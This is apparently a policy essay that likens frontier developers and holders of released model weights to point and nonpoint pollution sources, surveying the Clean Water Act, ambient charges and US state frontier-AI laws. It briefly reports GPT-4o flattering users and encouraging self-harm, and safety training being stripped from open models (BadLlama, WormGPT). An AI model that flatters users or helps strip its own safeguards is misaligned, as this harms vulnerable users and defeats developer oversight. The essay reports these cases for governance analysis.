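# Regulating a few frontier AI developers and the many users of released model weights

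## Why a few developers and many copies need different rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Training one takes large clusters of specialised chips and a lot of money, so only a handful of companies do it, and a government that wants to inspect or fine them knows who they are. Some of these companies keep their models on their own servers. Others publish them, after which anyone can copy, alter and run them without telling the developer or the state. Rules for the companies have little or no effect on the people who hold the copies. Environmental law has dealt with a similar contrast for some fifty years. A factory pipe has an owner, and an inspector can measure what comes out of it, but fertiliser washes into the same river from thousands of fields, and nobody can work out how much came from each.

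### Weights, closed models and open ones

The file a developer publishes contains the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the predictions better. The final weights hold most of what the model can do. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

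Developing a frontier model costs far more than running it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) says the most advanced models of that time cost tens of millions of dollars to develop and vastly less to run. Many more people could therefore misuse such a model than build one.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access as a service, so customers send their text to the company's computers and receive an answer. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, reject the division between open and closed. They split an AI system into eight components, including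 chips, data, weights, operating records and the people involved, each of which can be more or less open. Their objection matters for any law that has to define "open source", but control after release depends almost entirely on whether the weights are public, because people can run the model without the training data.

Other people can build on a finished model in two main ways. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A hospital might use it to teach a model medical terminology, and someone else might use it to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, and it works even on closed models because it requires only their outputs. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model for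 less than $600. Anderljung and colleagues describe the result, Alpaca, as an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. The researchers later took Alpaca offline over cost and safety, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed public.

### What ends on publication

A developer with a closed model can monitor what customers do, patch the model, suspend an account, or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of withdrawal. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI gave up the option of withdrawing gpt-oss-120b when it published that model's weights in August 2025. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, users were downloading the model more than three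 million times a month from Hugging Face, a repository for model files. If OpenAI deleted its copy there, the users would still have theirs.

The developer can no longer monitor or suspend users once their text stops passing through its computers. It can still patch the model by publishing a corrected version, but each downstream user decides whether to adopt it, and a criminal has no reason to.

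How well a safeguard survives the release of a model depends on whether it is part of the weights. Companies put filters around closed models to screen requests and answers, but anyone running released weights on their own computer can leave the filters off. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves, so every copy keeps the refusals until someone removes them by fine-tuning. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites BadLlama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose makers easily removed the safety training. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most make removal laborious.

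A closed service is still vulnerable, because users find prompts that get around its safeguards and thieves may steal the weights. Tse and colleagues add that even a closed provider sees little of what customers do with the answers.

### Five tests for a source of harm

A point source is a single identifiable outlet of harm whose output an inspector can measure and assign to an owner. A nonpoint source consists of many small, scattered contributors whose individual shares of a harm nobody can measure at reasonable cost. The distinction depends partly on what people build, since rain running off a car park is diffuse until a city channels it into a drain with an outlet. Under water law, regulators mostly issue permits for point sources such as pipes and draw up plans for nonpoint sources such as fields. The reasons for treating the two differently concern whether the actors are few, whether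 an authority can identify them, whether it can measure what each one contributes, whether each one can prevent the harm, and whether their control lasts.

A sewage works passes all five. The table applies them to four stages in the life of a model.

| Test | Training run | Closed service | Published weight file | Privately altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors? | Yes | Yes | One publisher, any number of holders | No |
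| Identifiable? | Mostly, through money and chips | Yes | The publisher is; most holders are not | Rarely |
| Contribution measurable? | Computing power yes, danger only in part | Largely, from logs | Downloads yes, uses no | No |
| Able to prevent the harm? | Yes, by testing, filtering data or stopping | Mostly | The publisher, until release | The holder, who may intend it |
| Does control last? | Until theft or publication | While the weights stay secret | No | Only the holder's |

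The third row is awkward even for frontier developers, which resemble point sources of pollution but whose hazards are harder to measure. A water permit can state a limit in milligrams per litre, but no comparable unit exists for the danger of a model. Many laws instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This is a rough substitute because, as Anderljung and colleagues explain, particular abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and testers cannot try every task a general model might perform.

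The last column fits small models best. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Many ordinary users will reach such a model through a host, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access. A host is easier to find than a private copy.

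Not every scattered source begins with a well-known model. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which regulators concentrate on closed, high-profile models running on large, trackable clusters of chips. It contrasts this with a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which AI departs from that pattern in five ways: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open weights. A small model trained in private may fail the second test from the start.

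### From one kind to the other in a day

A model can go from being controlled by one developer to being held by many users within hours. Until 5 August 2025, OpenAI could test, alter or delete gpt-oss-120b. Publishing the weights that day did not change them, but it removed any limit on how many people could hold a copy. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterwards.

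Model weights can also spread against the developer's wishes. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms.

Anderljung and colleagues used that case in 2023 to illustrate what they called the "proliferation problem": capabilities spread quickly through open release, reproduction or theft, which makes accountability harder. In their other examples, the delay before capabilities spread ranged from none to about two years. Nvidia published StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, and fake social media accounts were using its pictures the same year. An independent group took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Anderljung and colleagues warned that the examples were not necessarily typical and that some were beneficial.

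Two parts of their account are out of date. They expected others to match a newly announced result within one to two years, but open models now trail the best closed ones by months. They also judged that the models of 2023 did not yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. Three years later, Casper and colleagues cite closed developers' own reports that their models are approaching critical risk thresholds.

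### Where the pollution comparison is weak

Advice and subsidies can help reduce fertiliser runoff because it is a by-product of farming. Farmers do not want algae in the lake, and keeping fertiliser on the field saves them money. But some users of open models want to cause harm, and advice will not stop them. Nobel and colleagues describe how criminals have used WormGPT, a derivative of the open model GPT-J, to write malware and phishing emails. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many other users are more like the farmers, because fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a user who learns of this may well want to repair them.

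Damage from runoff also accumulates across farms, so a rule that nine farms in ten obey achieves most of its purpose, whereas a single person can cause a catastrophe by misusing a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people hold a dangerous model and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Taking the model away from nine holders in ten at random would cut that to about 10%. But compliance is not random, and if the nine in ten who obey a rule were never going to hurt anyone, the chance would stay close to 63%.

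Many AI harms are less dramatic and do accumulate. *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026) compares them to leaded petrol, which lowered the intelligence of a generation of children although no single tank of fuel caused a measurable injury. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, also compare algorithmic harms to pollution because they affect whole communities. One of their cases involves a single supplier, ID.me, whose facial identification service was adopted by the US government for unemployment benefits and failed to recognise a claimant's face. Even with leaded petrol, which was burned in millions of vehicles, relatively few refineries added the lead. Widespread harm can therefore come from a few sources, and it is worth looking for them before giving up on control.

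The comparison with fertiliser pollution fails most plainly on cleanup. A river can slowly recover once the fertiliser stops, but weights do not decay, and deleting one copy leaves the rest. *AI Model Registries* notes that a dangerous open model has no single point of access that anyone could block. A copy may also become more capable over time, as users find better prompts and connect it to better tools.

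Finally, unlike runoff, copies of model weights are useful to the people who download them. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power. Some research into how models work requires access to the weights. A hospital can run a model on its own premises without sending patient records to a supplier, and speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Small firms can enter a market that a few companies would otherwise control. Z.AI, which co-developed the framework, publishes open models and so has an interest in arguing for these benefits, but they are fairly concrete. Nobel and colleagues cite a test in which Meta's open Llama 3.1 matched leading closed models at suggesting diagnoses for complex cases from a Boston teaching hospital.

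*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes the stronger claim that closing access on its own pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. How far this holds depends on a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If comparable weights already circulate, a ban mostly moves users to those, but a model well ahead of anything public has no substitute yet.

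### Earlier comparisons with pollution

Writers have compared AI with pollution before, mostly for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI and includes pollution twice, once for the energy and supply chains that AI consumes and once for AI's effect on the quality of online information. According to its abstract, Ellen Goodman's article *Regulatory Analogies, LLMs, and Generative AI* treats pollution as one of four models for regulation, along with nuclear weapons, consumer products and pharmaceuticals. An essay in Just Security compares the spread of AI with that of plastics.

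A Tech Policy Press article on an "AI superfund" comes closer to the question of sources, arguing that dividing responsibility for harm may be easier than some think because a handful of labs have deployed the most advanced models. That works for services the labs run themselves, but the article's list includes Meta, and counting Meta's models does not show who altered a copy of one or what they did with it. The contrast in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* is closer in substance to the distinction between point and nonpoint sources, though its terms come from the theory of technological change. There does not seem to be an established literature that sorts AI actors this way, so the comparison has had little criticism that would show where else it fails.

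### The party able to prevent harm at least cost

When several people could each have prevented a harm, one long-standing answer in the economics of law is to put the duty on whoever could have done so at the lowest cost. That cost has to include lost benefits, because refusing to publish a model may cost the developer little but deprive researchers, hospitals and small firms of large benefits.

Before release, the developer is often the party best placed to prevent harm. Casper and colleagues describe a way to filter dangerous material out of training data that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The method also removed many harmless documents, and another team's filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, so filtering is not guaranteed to work. Still, nobody later in the chain can do the job as well, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it.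 Tse and colleagues conclude that because an open release removes most later controls, it should trigger precautions at a lower level of measured danger than a closed one.

After release, who should bear the duty to prevent harm depends on the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog essay on open weights, divides responsibility by the choices each party makes: developers control training and release, product builders control what a system may do, and users control deliberate misuse. This division is hard to fault on fairness, but it leaves a gap in prevention. Deliberate misusers could prevent the harm most easily, by not committing it, but they are the people an authority is least likely to find in time. The duty therefore has to fall on the party that can prevent the harm most easily among those an authority can reach. That directs attention to control points, places in the chain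 from training to harm where a small number of actors can still see or stop what passes, such as a host, a repository, or the supplier of a material that an attacker needs.

People who modify models are harder to classify. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several ways of deciding which of them to regulate. Regulating those who control the weights would cover the people better able to reduce risk, but it may look like a penalty on open models. The computing power used for a modification is easy to measure and tends to identify the actors with the most resources, but a threshold based on it misses modifications that need little computing power and still raise the risk. Removing safeguards can be one of these, so such a threshold may cover a large firm adapting a model for its customers but miss a person who removes the model's refusals.

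## Water pollution: permits for pipes, plans for farm runoff

The US Congress passed the Clean Water Act in 1972, overriding President Nixon's veto. The Act aimed to make all waters safe for fishing and swimming by 1983 and to end the discharge of pollutants into navigable waters by 1985. The country missed both goals. The Act required permits with enforceable limits for discharges from pipes, and that pollution has fallen substantially. It relied on state plans, and later grants, to control runoff from fields, with poor results.

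Before 1972, federal law was weak even against factories. *US Water Pollution Regulation over the Past Half Century* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2019) describes a 1948 law whose rules Congress considered almost unenforceable. Cleveland banned refineries from discharging oil into the Cuyahoga River, which caught fire more than a dozen times, but the penalty was a rarely imposed $10 fine. The 1972 Act regulated factories but largely ignored farms, because few people then saw farm pollution as an important problem, it was harder to monitor, and the US federal system generally leaves land use decisions to the states.

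### The discharge permit

The Act forbids anyone to discharge a pollutant from a point source into navigable waters without a permit. It defines a point source as a "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, a ditch, a well or a ship. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can issue permits itself, but it usually authorises a state agency to do so under its supervision.

A permit states how much of each pollutant the plant may release. The EPA sets technology-based limits for a whole industry, such as papermaking, by studying what its plants can achieve with available treatment at an affordable cost. Existing factories, new factories and city sewage works each have their own standard. A plant can use any equipment as long as its outflow meets the limit. If the river would fail its quality standard even with every plant complying, the permit writer calculates a lower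 limit for those plants, based on how much pollution the river can take and still meet the standard.

Technology-based limits let a regulator act without first proving what one factory's waste does to a river. Because the limits are uniform across the country, they also addressed a concern in Congress that southern states were using weak regulation to attract manufacturers. The drawback is cost, since a plant on a large, clean river has to meet the same limits as one on a small, dirty river.

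Plants do most of the measuring themselves. The permit specifies how to take samples and which tests to run, and the operator sends the results to the agency, which occasionally inspects some facilities. An operator breaks the law by exceeding a limit or by failing to monitor or report. The agency can seek a court order, impose fines and, for crimes, ask for a prison sentence. If it does nothing, private citizens can sue the polluter after giving notice, and they may be able to use the polluter's own reports as evidence.

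Fines seem to affect other plants as well as the one fined. Keiser and Shapiro cite a study by Shimshack and Ward, who followed about 250 paper mills in 28 states over 14 years. After a regulator fined one mill, reported emissions of two common pollutants tended to fall at that mill and at others in the same state. However, the mills reported their own emissions, so some of the fall could reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution. Permits also have gaps, as they concentrate on five conventional pollutants and 126 toxic ones, while US industry makes, processes or imports some 33,000 chemical substances.

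Alongside the permits, the federal government gave cities about 35,000 grants to improve their sewage works. Keiser and Shapiro estimate that the projects that received grants between 1960 and 2005 cost about $870 billion over their lifetimes in 2017 dollars, including $230 billion in federal grants. Much of the reduction in pollution from pipes therefore came from subsidies as well as from the threat of punishment.

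### Cleaner rivers at a high price

City sewage works removed about 20% of the oxygen-consuming matter in sewage, a common measure of pollution, in 1940 and nearly 70% by 1996. The rivers improved too. Keiser and Shapiro combined 14.6 million readings from 265,000 monitoring sites and found that the share showing water unsafe for fishing fell from nearly 30% in 1972 to about 15% by 2014.

Pollution may have fallen for reasons other than the Act, because some dirty factories closed or moved abroad in the same years. *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* (Keiser and Shapiro, 2017) isolated the effect of the Act's grants by comparing water upstream and downstream of sewage works, before and after each grant. A change in the regional economy would usually affect the water on both sides of a works, whereas better treatment helps only the water downstream. The grants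 reduced pollution for 25 miles downstream and for 30 years. But making one mile of river fishable for one year cost about $1.5 million, and the estimated rise in house values was smaller than the cost of the grants.

Official cost-benefit studies are no more encouraging. Keiser and Shapiro find that federal surface-water rules from 1992 to 2017 had 79 cents of estimated benefit for every dollar of cost, compared with more than $12 for air pollution rules. When the EPA tightened limits for meat and poultry plants in 2004, it expected costs of $42 million to $58 million a year and benefits of $2.6 million.

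These figures may be too low. Many of the studies assume that treatment plants remove any pollution from drinking water before it reaches people, so they count little or no health benefit. People may also value a clean Lake Michigan even if they never visit it, and that value is hard to measure in dollars. Still, part of the expense probably comes from requiring permits for pipes but not for farm runoff. Keiser and Shapiro argue that the country could have cut pollution by the same total amount for less money if, among other changes, it had regulated agriculture.

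### Plans, pollution budgets and grants for runoff

The 1972 Act required states and local governments to write area-wide plans that identified farm pollution and ways to control it. Federal money for the plans had run out by 1980, and runoff had hardly changed. In 1987 Congress added a grant programme, usually called Section 319. A state has to list the waters that runoff keeps below standard, identify farming practices that would help, and write a management programme. The EPA then helps to pay for projects, but the state does not have to carry out the programme. Senator George Mitchell, who sponsored the amendment, told the Senate that a state could decide not to control runoff, according to *Nonpoint source pollution measures in the Clean Water Act have no detectable impact* (Tomczyk, Naslund and colleagues, 2023).

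Another part of the Act covers pipes and land together. When a river or lake fails its standard, the state must calculate the most pollutant the water can take, called the "total maximum daily load", and divide it among the sources. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives a Californian example in *Clean Water Act* (2013). A regional water board limited the pipes on one water body to a combined 5.5 pounds of nitrogen a day. It limited the surrounding land, which was releasing about 84 pounds a day, to 8.5 pounds, a cut of about 90%.

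The two parts of such a budget differ in legal force. The state writes the 5.5 pounds into permits, so a plant that exceeds its share breaks the law, but the 8.5 pounds bind nobody in particular. Some budgets at least describe the work needed. The one for Oregon's South Santiam River, for example, sets out where to restore stream channels and native plants. The budget for Mariposa Lake in Iowa, by contrast, sets a single phosphorus limit for 580 acres of farmland and does not identify which parts of the land release the most.

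States did little about budgets until the mid-1990s, when citizen groups sued the EPA. By August 2013 the agency had approved 50,184 budgets. About half dealt only with runoff, and 5% only with pipes. Most are small, but the budget for Chesapeake Bay covers parts of six states and the District of Columbia. That budget required a 26% cut in nitrogen from all managed sources between 2009 and 2025, and a 36% cut from farms, according to Choices, a magazine of the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association.

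Governments mostly offer farmers money to reduce runoff. They might pay part of the cost of fencing cattle away from a stream, or of planting a strip of grass along the bank to absorb fertiliser. The EPA's runoff programme budget averaged $196.5 million a year nationwide. The Department of Agriculture has more to spend, but much of it goes elsewhere. Its Environmental Quality Incentives Program received $1.4 billion in 2012 and reserved $33 million for watersheds with impaired or threatened water.

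In the 2008 Farm Bill, Congress also barred the Department of Agriculture from disclosing which farms receive its conservation money, or where they are, unless the farmer agrees. EPA officials told GAO that this was the biggest gap in their knowledge of what was being done about runoff. The department pays for projects in more than a thousand watersheds, but the EPA generally cannot match them to the lakes they are supposed to help.

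A few states go further than federal law. Pennsylvania requires farms to have a plan for keeping soil on the land, and Washington requires dairies to have one for managing nutrients such as those in manure. Officials in both states told GAO that these rules are limited and that success still depends largely on volunteers.

### How far the plans worked

GAO asked state officials about a random sample of 191 budgets, all more than five years old, and received answers on 177. The officials reported that 83% of the budgets had met their targets for pipes and 20% had met their targets for runoff.

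The gap is far too wide to be sampling error, but it overstates how much the permits accomplished. The figures are officials' judgements, not measurements. Many of the targets for pipes also required no change. When the EPA checked 399 limits that budgets had set for pipes, 68% were already consistent with the existing permits. A target for runoff may require something closer to the 90% cut in California.

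Few of the budgets led to clean water. A study of 63 budgets in Ohio and West Virginia found pollution control work in 29 of the watersheds, some improvement in 12 and full recovery in 2. One reason may be that many budgets are poor guides to action. Water experts reviewed 25 of them for GAO and found that 12 had vague or no information on what had to be done or who should do it. The EPA estimated that at past rates of funding and progress, it would take more than 1,000 years to restore the waters that runoff has impaired.

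Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether states that did more about runoff ended up with cleaner water. They estimated trends in nitrogen and phosphorus in the lakes and streams of 48 states between about 2007 and 2019, adjusting for differences in population, land use, fertiliser and animal feed. They detected no effect from section 319 spending, numerical limits on nutrients, or the effort states put into surveying their waters. Within their margin of error, an extra dollar of spending per square kilometre, or about $343,000 in the average state, would lower phosphorus by at most 0.004 micrograms per litre a year, compared with a level of about 91 micrograms per litre in the median US stream.

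Useless policy is only one possible explanation for this result. Decades of surplus fertiliser remain in soil and groundwater and keep leaking out. In a model of one Iowa watershed, nitrate in the stream took 19 years to halve after farmers stopped using fertiliser altogether, compared with one year if the ground held no old nitrogen. A study that covers about a decade could therefore easily miss the benefit of a good programme. Some individual projects have produced measurable local improvements, and the sums involved are so small that the result is weak evidence about what a well-funded programme would do. Still, the result fits the national readings that Keiser and Shapiro collected, in which most pollutants declined substantially but farm pollutants such as nitrates did not.

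When Congress added the grants in 1987, some members called them a starting point that Congress should revisit if voluntary methods failed. GAO advised Congress in 2013 to reconsider the voluntary approach, and closed the recommendation in 2017 because Congress had not acted on it. GAO also asked the EPA to require fuller budgets by regulation. As of December 2023, the EPA still said it lacked the authority to do so, and GAO still disagreed.

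### Charging every farm for the whole lake

Economists often favour a charge on each tonne of pollution because it lets each polluter find the cheapest way to cut. An ordinary charge requires a meter on every source. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed a charge based on pollution measured only in the lake. Her 1988 journal version became a standard reference, and economists now call the idea an ambient charge or ambient tax because it depends on pollution in the surrounding water.

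Segerson started from the problem that a regulator often knows which farms drain into a lake but cannot trace the pollution to any one of them. Monitoring every farm costs too much, and the weather affects how much of a farm's fertiliser reaches the water. She adapted her solution from the economics of teams, which deals with the similar problem of an employer who can see a team's output but not how much effort each member made.

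Suppose ten farms drain into a lake. Each loses 10 tonnes of nitrogen a year if it does nothing, and each tonne that reaches the lake does $100 of damage. On every farm, the first tonne costs $30 to prevent, the second $60, the third $90 and the fourth $120. The best outcome is for each farm to cut 3 tonnes, since preventing a fourth would cost more than the damage it avoids. That leaves 70 tonnes a year entering the lake. The regulator can measure this total but not each farm's share of it.

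Dividing the cost of the damage among the farms doesn't prevent the runoff. If the ten farms split a bill of $100 for each excess tonne, a farm that spends $30 to prevent a tonne saves only $10. No farm will do that, so all 100 tonnes reach the lake.

Segerson would charge every farm the full $100 for each tonne by which the lake exceeds its target. Under this charge, preventing a tonne saves a farm $100 whatever its neighbours do, so each farm makes the three cuts that are worth making. A farm that refuses to make them saves $180 but adds $300 to its own bill and $300 to every other farm's.

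But the payments no longer match the damage. If the regulator sets the target at 60 tonnes and the lake contains 70, the excess does $1,000 of damage, but each farm pays $1,000, for a total of $10,000. Segerson's basic scheme also pays farms when pollution falls below the target. After a dry year with only 50 tonnes, the government would pay out $10,000 for an improvement worth $1,000. A target of 70 tonnes would avoid most of this in an average year, but the regulator would have to know the farms' costs fairly well to choose it.

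The general formula adds a fixed penalty. If x is the measured amount of pollution and X the target, a farm pays

t(x − X) + k when x is above X, and t(x − X) when it is not,

where t is the charge per tonne and k the penalty. A regulator can use either part alone. The penalty works by changing the odds. Suppose one tonne less from a farm raises the chance that the lake meets its target by two percentage points. With a penalty of $5,000 on every farm and no charge per tonne, that tonne is worth 0.02 × $5,000, or $100, to the farm, as before. The government then never has to pay anyone, but a farmer who has made every sensible cut may still lose $5,000 because of a wet spring. Using both parts lets the regulator keep the payments to farmers small.

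Segerson lists several advantages: farmers choose their own methods, nobody has to inspect the fields, and a farmer has a reason not to spread fertiliser just before a storm. But the regulator needs more information than it first appears. It has to estimate the damage, the farms' costs and how each farm's actions change the lake, which takes a model of the whole watershed. Farms near the water may need different rates from farms far away, and Segerson warned that unequal rates might be illegal. She also assumes that farmers do not mind risk and correctly predict what their neighbours will do. It is also unclear whether voters would accept charging a farmer an amount that depends on the neighbours and the rain.

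The charge may be more useful as a threat. Segerson and Wu (2006) analysed a scheme in which farmers cut pollution voluntarily and face an ambient tax if that fails. In their model, the threat can produce the cheapest combination of cuts, but other outcomes may also be possible unless the regulator designs the tax carefully. A threat to reduce farm subsidies would work equally well. Under the US programme, cuts have been voluntary since 1987, with no credible threat behind them.

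Economists have also tested ambient charges in laboratories, with students playing the polluters for real money. Groups often come close to the target on average, but some players cut pollution too much and others too little, so the total cost is higher than necessary. Letting the players talk can make things worse when the scheme pays them for beating the target, because they may agree to cut far more than is worthwhile to collect the subsidy.

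No government appears to have adopted the pure charge for farm runoff. The nearest large example is in Florida, where a 1994 law taxes farmland in the Everglades Agricultural Area by the acre. Farmers can earn credits that hold the tax down if the phosphorus leaving the whole basin falls by more than the required 25%, as it has in most years. But the same farms need permits that require particular practices, so it is hard to say how much the shared incentive contributed to the reduction.

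### Other ways to reach scattered sources

The table lists the main instruments for pipes and for runoff.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What the authority must observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge permit | The owner of each pipe | The outflow | Misses pollutants it does not list |
| Charge per tonne, or tradable permits | The owner of each pipe | The outflow | Useless without a reliable meter |
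| Pollution budget and state plan | Pipes, through their permits | The river or lake | No farm has to act |
| Grants for better practices | Farmers who apply | The work it pays for | Reaches only volunteers |
| Ambient charge | Every farm in the watershed | The river or lake | Each farm's bill depends on the others |
| Tax on an input, or a change to the product | Makers, sellers or buyers | Sales | Treats harmless and harmful uses alike |
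| Required practices | Every farm | Work on the land | Rigid, and costly to inspect |
| Trading between pipes and farms | Pipes with a limit | The outflow, and an estimate for the farm | The estimate may be wrong |
| Reclassification as a point source | The largest scattered sources | A site or a drain | Leaves out small sources |

Input rules can target a pollutant while only a few firms handle it, before it spreads. When US states banned phosphate from laundry detergent, they only had to regulate a small number of manufacturers to reach millions of households. A fertiliser tax would be less precise, because it costs the same on a flat field far from water as on a slope beside a stream. Segerson makes a similar objection to taxing soil loss, because the land that erodes most is not always the land that pollutes most. But input rules need not ruin farmers. *Exploring Trade-Offs Between Profit,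 Yield, and the Environmental Footprint of Potential Nitrogen Fertilizer Regulations* modelled nitrogen policies for Illinois and estimated that compensating farmers would cost $147 million a year, compared with the $167 million that one existing conservation programme cost there in 2020.

Required practices are easier to check than pollution because an inspector can see a fence or a strip of grass. But the best practice varies from field to field, so a single rule for all farms wastes money on some of them, and a separate rule for each is usually impractical. Economists have also proposed random fines and contracts tailored to different types of farm. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) covers these and several other ideas.

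Trading lets a polluter with a discharge limit pay farms to cut pollution instead of making the whole cut itself. If a sewage works must spend $500 to remove another tonne of nitrogen, and a farm could prevent a tonne for $30, both can gain when the works pays the farm. Regulators often require more than one tonne from the farm for each tonne from the pipe, because they can only estimate how much the farm prevents. Sewage works buy these cuts only because the law limits their discharge, so a watershed without strict limits on pipes has no market. Keiser and Shapiro list the scarcity of such markets among the Act's continuing problems.

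Lawyers and officials have worked hard to broaden the Act's reach over runoff, and Choices' *Addressing Death by a Thousand Cuts* describes several attempts. The main approach is to treat a large scattered source as a point source. The boundary between the two categories is partly a political choice. The Act's definition of a point source already includes "concentrated animal feeding operations", meaning big feedlots, although rain carries much of their manure into rivers. But it excludes farm stormwater and the water that drains off irrigated fields, even if that water reaches the river through a ditch.

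This kind of boundary encourages polluters to avoid regulation. A feedlot can get rid of manure cheaply by spreading it on nearby fields, where rain may wash it away as exempt farm runoff. Under a 2005 court decision, *Waterkeeper Alliance v. EPA*, the EPA can treat that runoff as the feedlot's own discharge if the operator spread too much manure.

Storm drains show how far reclassification can extend a permit system. Oil, litter and lawn fertiliser come from countless people in a city, but rain carries them into drains that the city owns. Congress brought these drains into the permit system in 1987, and the EPA issued rules for larger cities in 1990 and for many smaller ones in 1999. By 2018 about 7,550 drainage systems needed permits. They served more than 80% of the population but drained only 4% of the land, so the permits left out most of the countryside.

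A permit for a city's drains is also harder to enforce than one for a factory, because the city controls the pipes but not the people who drop things into them. When the EPA checked 399 limits for pipes, 21% needed a permit revision that no agency had yet made, and all of these were for storm drains or sewers that overflow in heavy rain.

### When the pipe stops short of the sea

A pollutant that leaves a pipe can reach the sea indirectly. The county sewage works at Lahaina, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, pumped around four million gallons of treated sewage a day into wells. Much of it travelled about half a mile through groundwater to the Pacific. A well counts as a point source, but the county argued that it needed no permit because the wells discharged into the ground. Environmental groups replied that the pollution in the ocean could be traced to the wells.

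In *County of Maui v. Hawaii Wildlife Fund* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law requires a permit for a direct discharge or its "functional equivalent". The court rejected the county's reading, which would have let any factory avoid the law by ending its pipe a few yards from the shore. It also rejected a lower court's rule, based on whether the pollution was fairly traceable, which might have required permits for pollution that took many years to reach a river.

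Judges have to decide case by case what is equivalent. The Court said time and distance will usually matter most. It also listed the material the pollutant travels through, how much the pollutant is diluted or changed, what share of it reaches the water, how and where it enters, and whether it is still recognisably the same pollution. In 2021 a district court applied these factors and held that Maui County needed a permit.

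The publisher of a model's weights is also some distance from the eventual harm. One user may misuse the unaltered weights on the day of their release, while another may misuse a heavily fine-tuned version years later. Under the Court's factors, the first case would look much more like a direct discharge than the second.

### Why a charge on the total would not suit released weights

An ambient charge might work on a lake because the authority knows who farms the watershed and can measure the nitrogen in the water. The farmers run businesses and will change their practices to save money. The damage also builds up gradually, so the regulator can set a price per tonne and correct that price if it is wrong.

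The most obvious problem with charging users of released weights is identifying who would have to pay. A regulator can see a farmer's field, but most holders of a model never have to identify themselves. An authority could partly measure total misuse by counting reports of synthetic abuse images or phishing emails, for example, but it would miss many cases and often be unable to tell whether an open or a closed model was involved. Ordinary companies would respond to a charge, but criminals who already hide from the police would not pay it.

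The gap between total payments and damage also grows with the number of payers. Ten farms together pay ten times the excess damage, and a million holders of a model would together pay a million times that damage. The scheme makes no sense for a catastrophe. If one person used a model to cause $10 billion of damage, every holder would owe $10 billion. Hardly anyone could pay that, and holders would be charged only after the disaster.

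The charge would suit hosts of open models better. An authority could list many of them, they respond to costs, and some of the harm their customers do is gradual. But a host can keep records of its customers' use, and a regulator that can see those records can charge or fine that host directly, without billing the others for the total.

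## US rules for frontier developers and the exclusion of open models

California, New York and Illinois now regulate frontier developers in roughly the way the Clean Water Act regulates factories. Their laws cover a few companies, require them to report on themselves and let the state attorney general seek fines. Unlike a water permit, which limits how much of each pollutant a plant may release, these laws let each large developer write its own safety plan and penalise it for breaking that plan. None of them exempts open-weight models, although they require little once the weights are public. The White House has a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, which reportedly covers only closed models.

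### Three state laws on one pattern

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December. On 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that she had negotiated with legislators, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought most of the Act into line with California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

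All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by its developer. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed the compute threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

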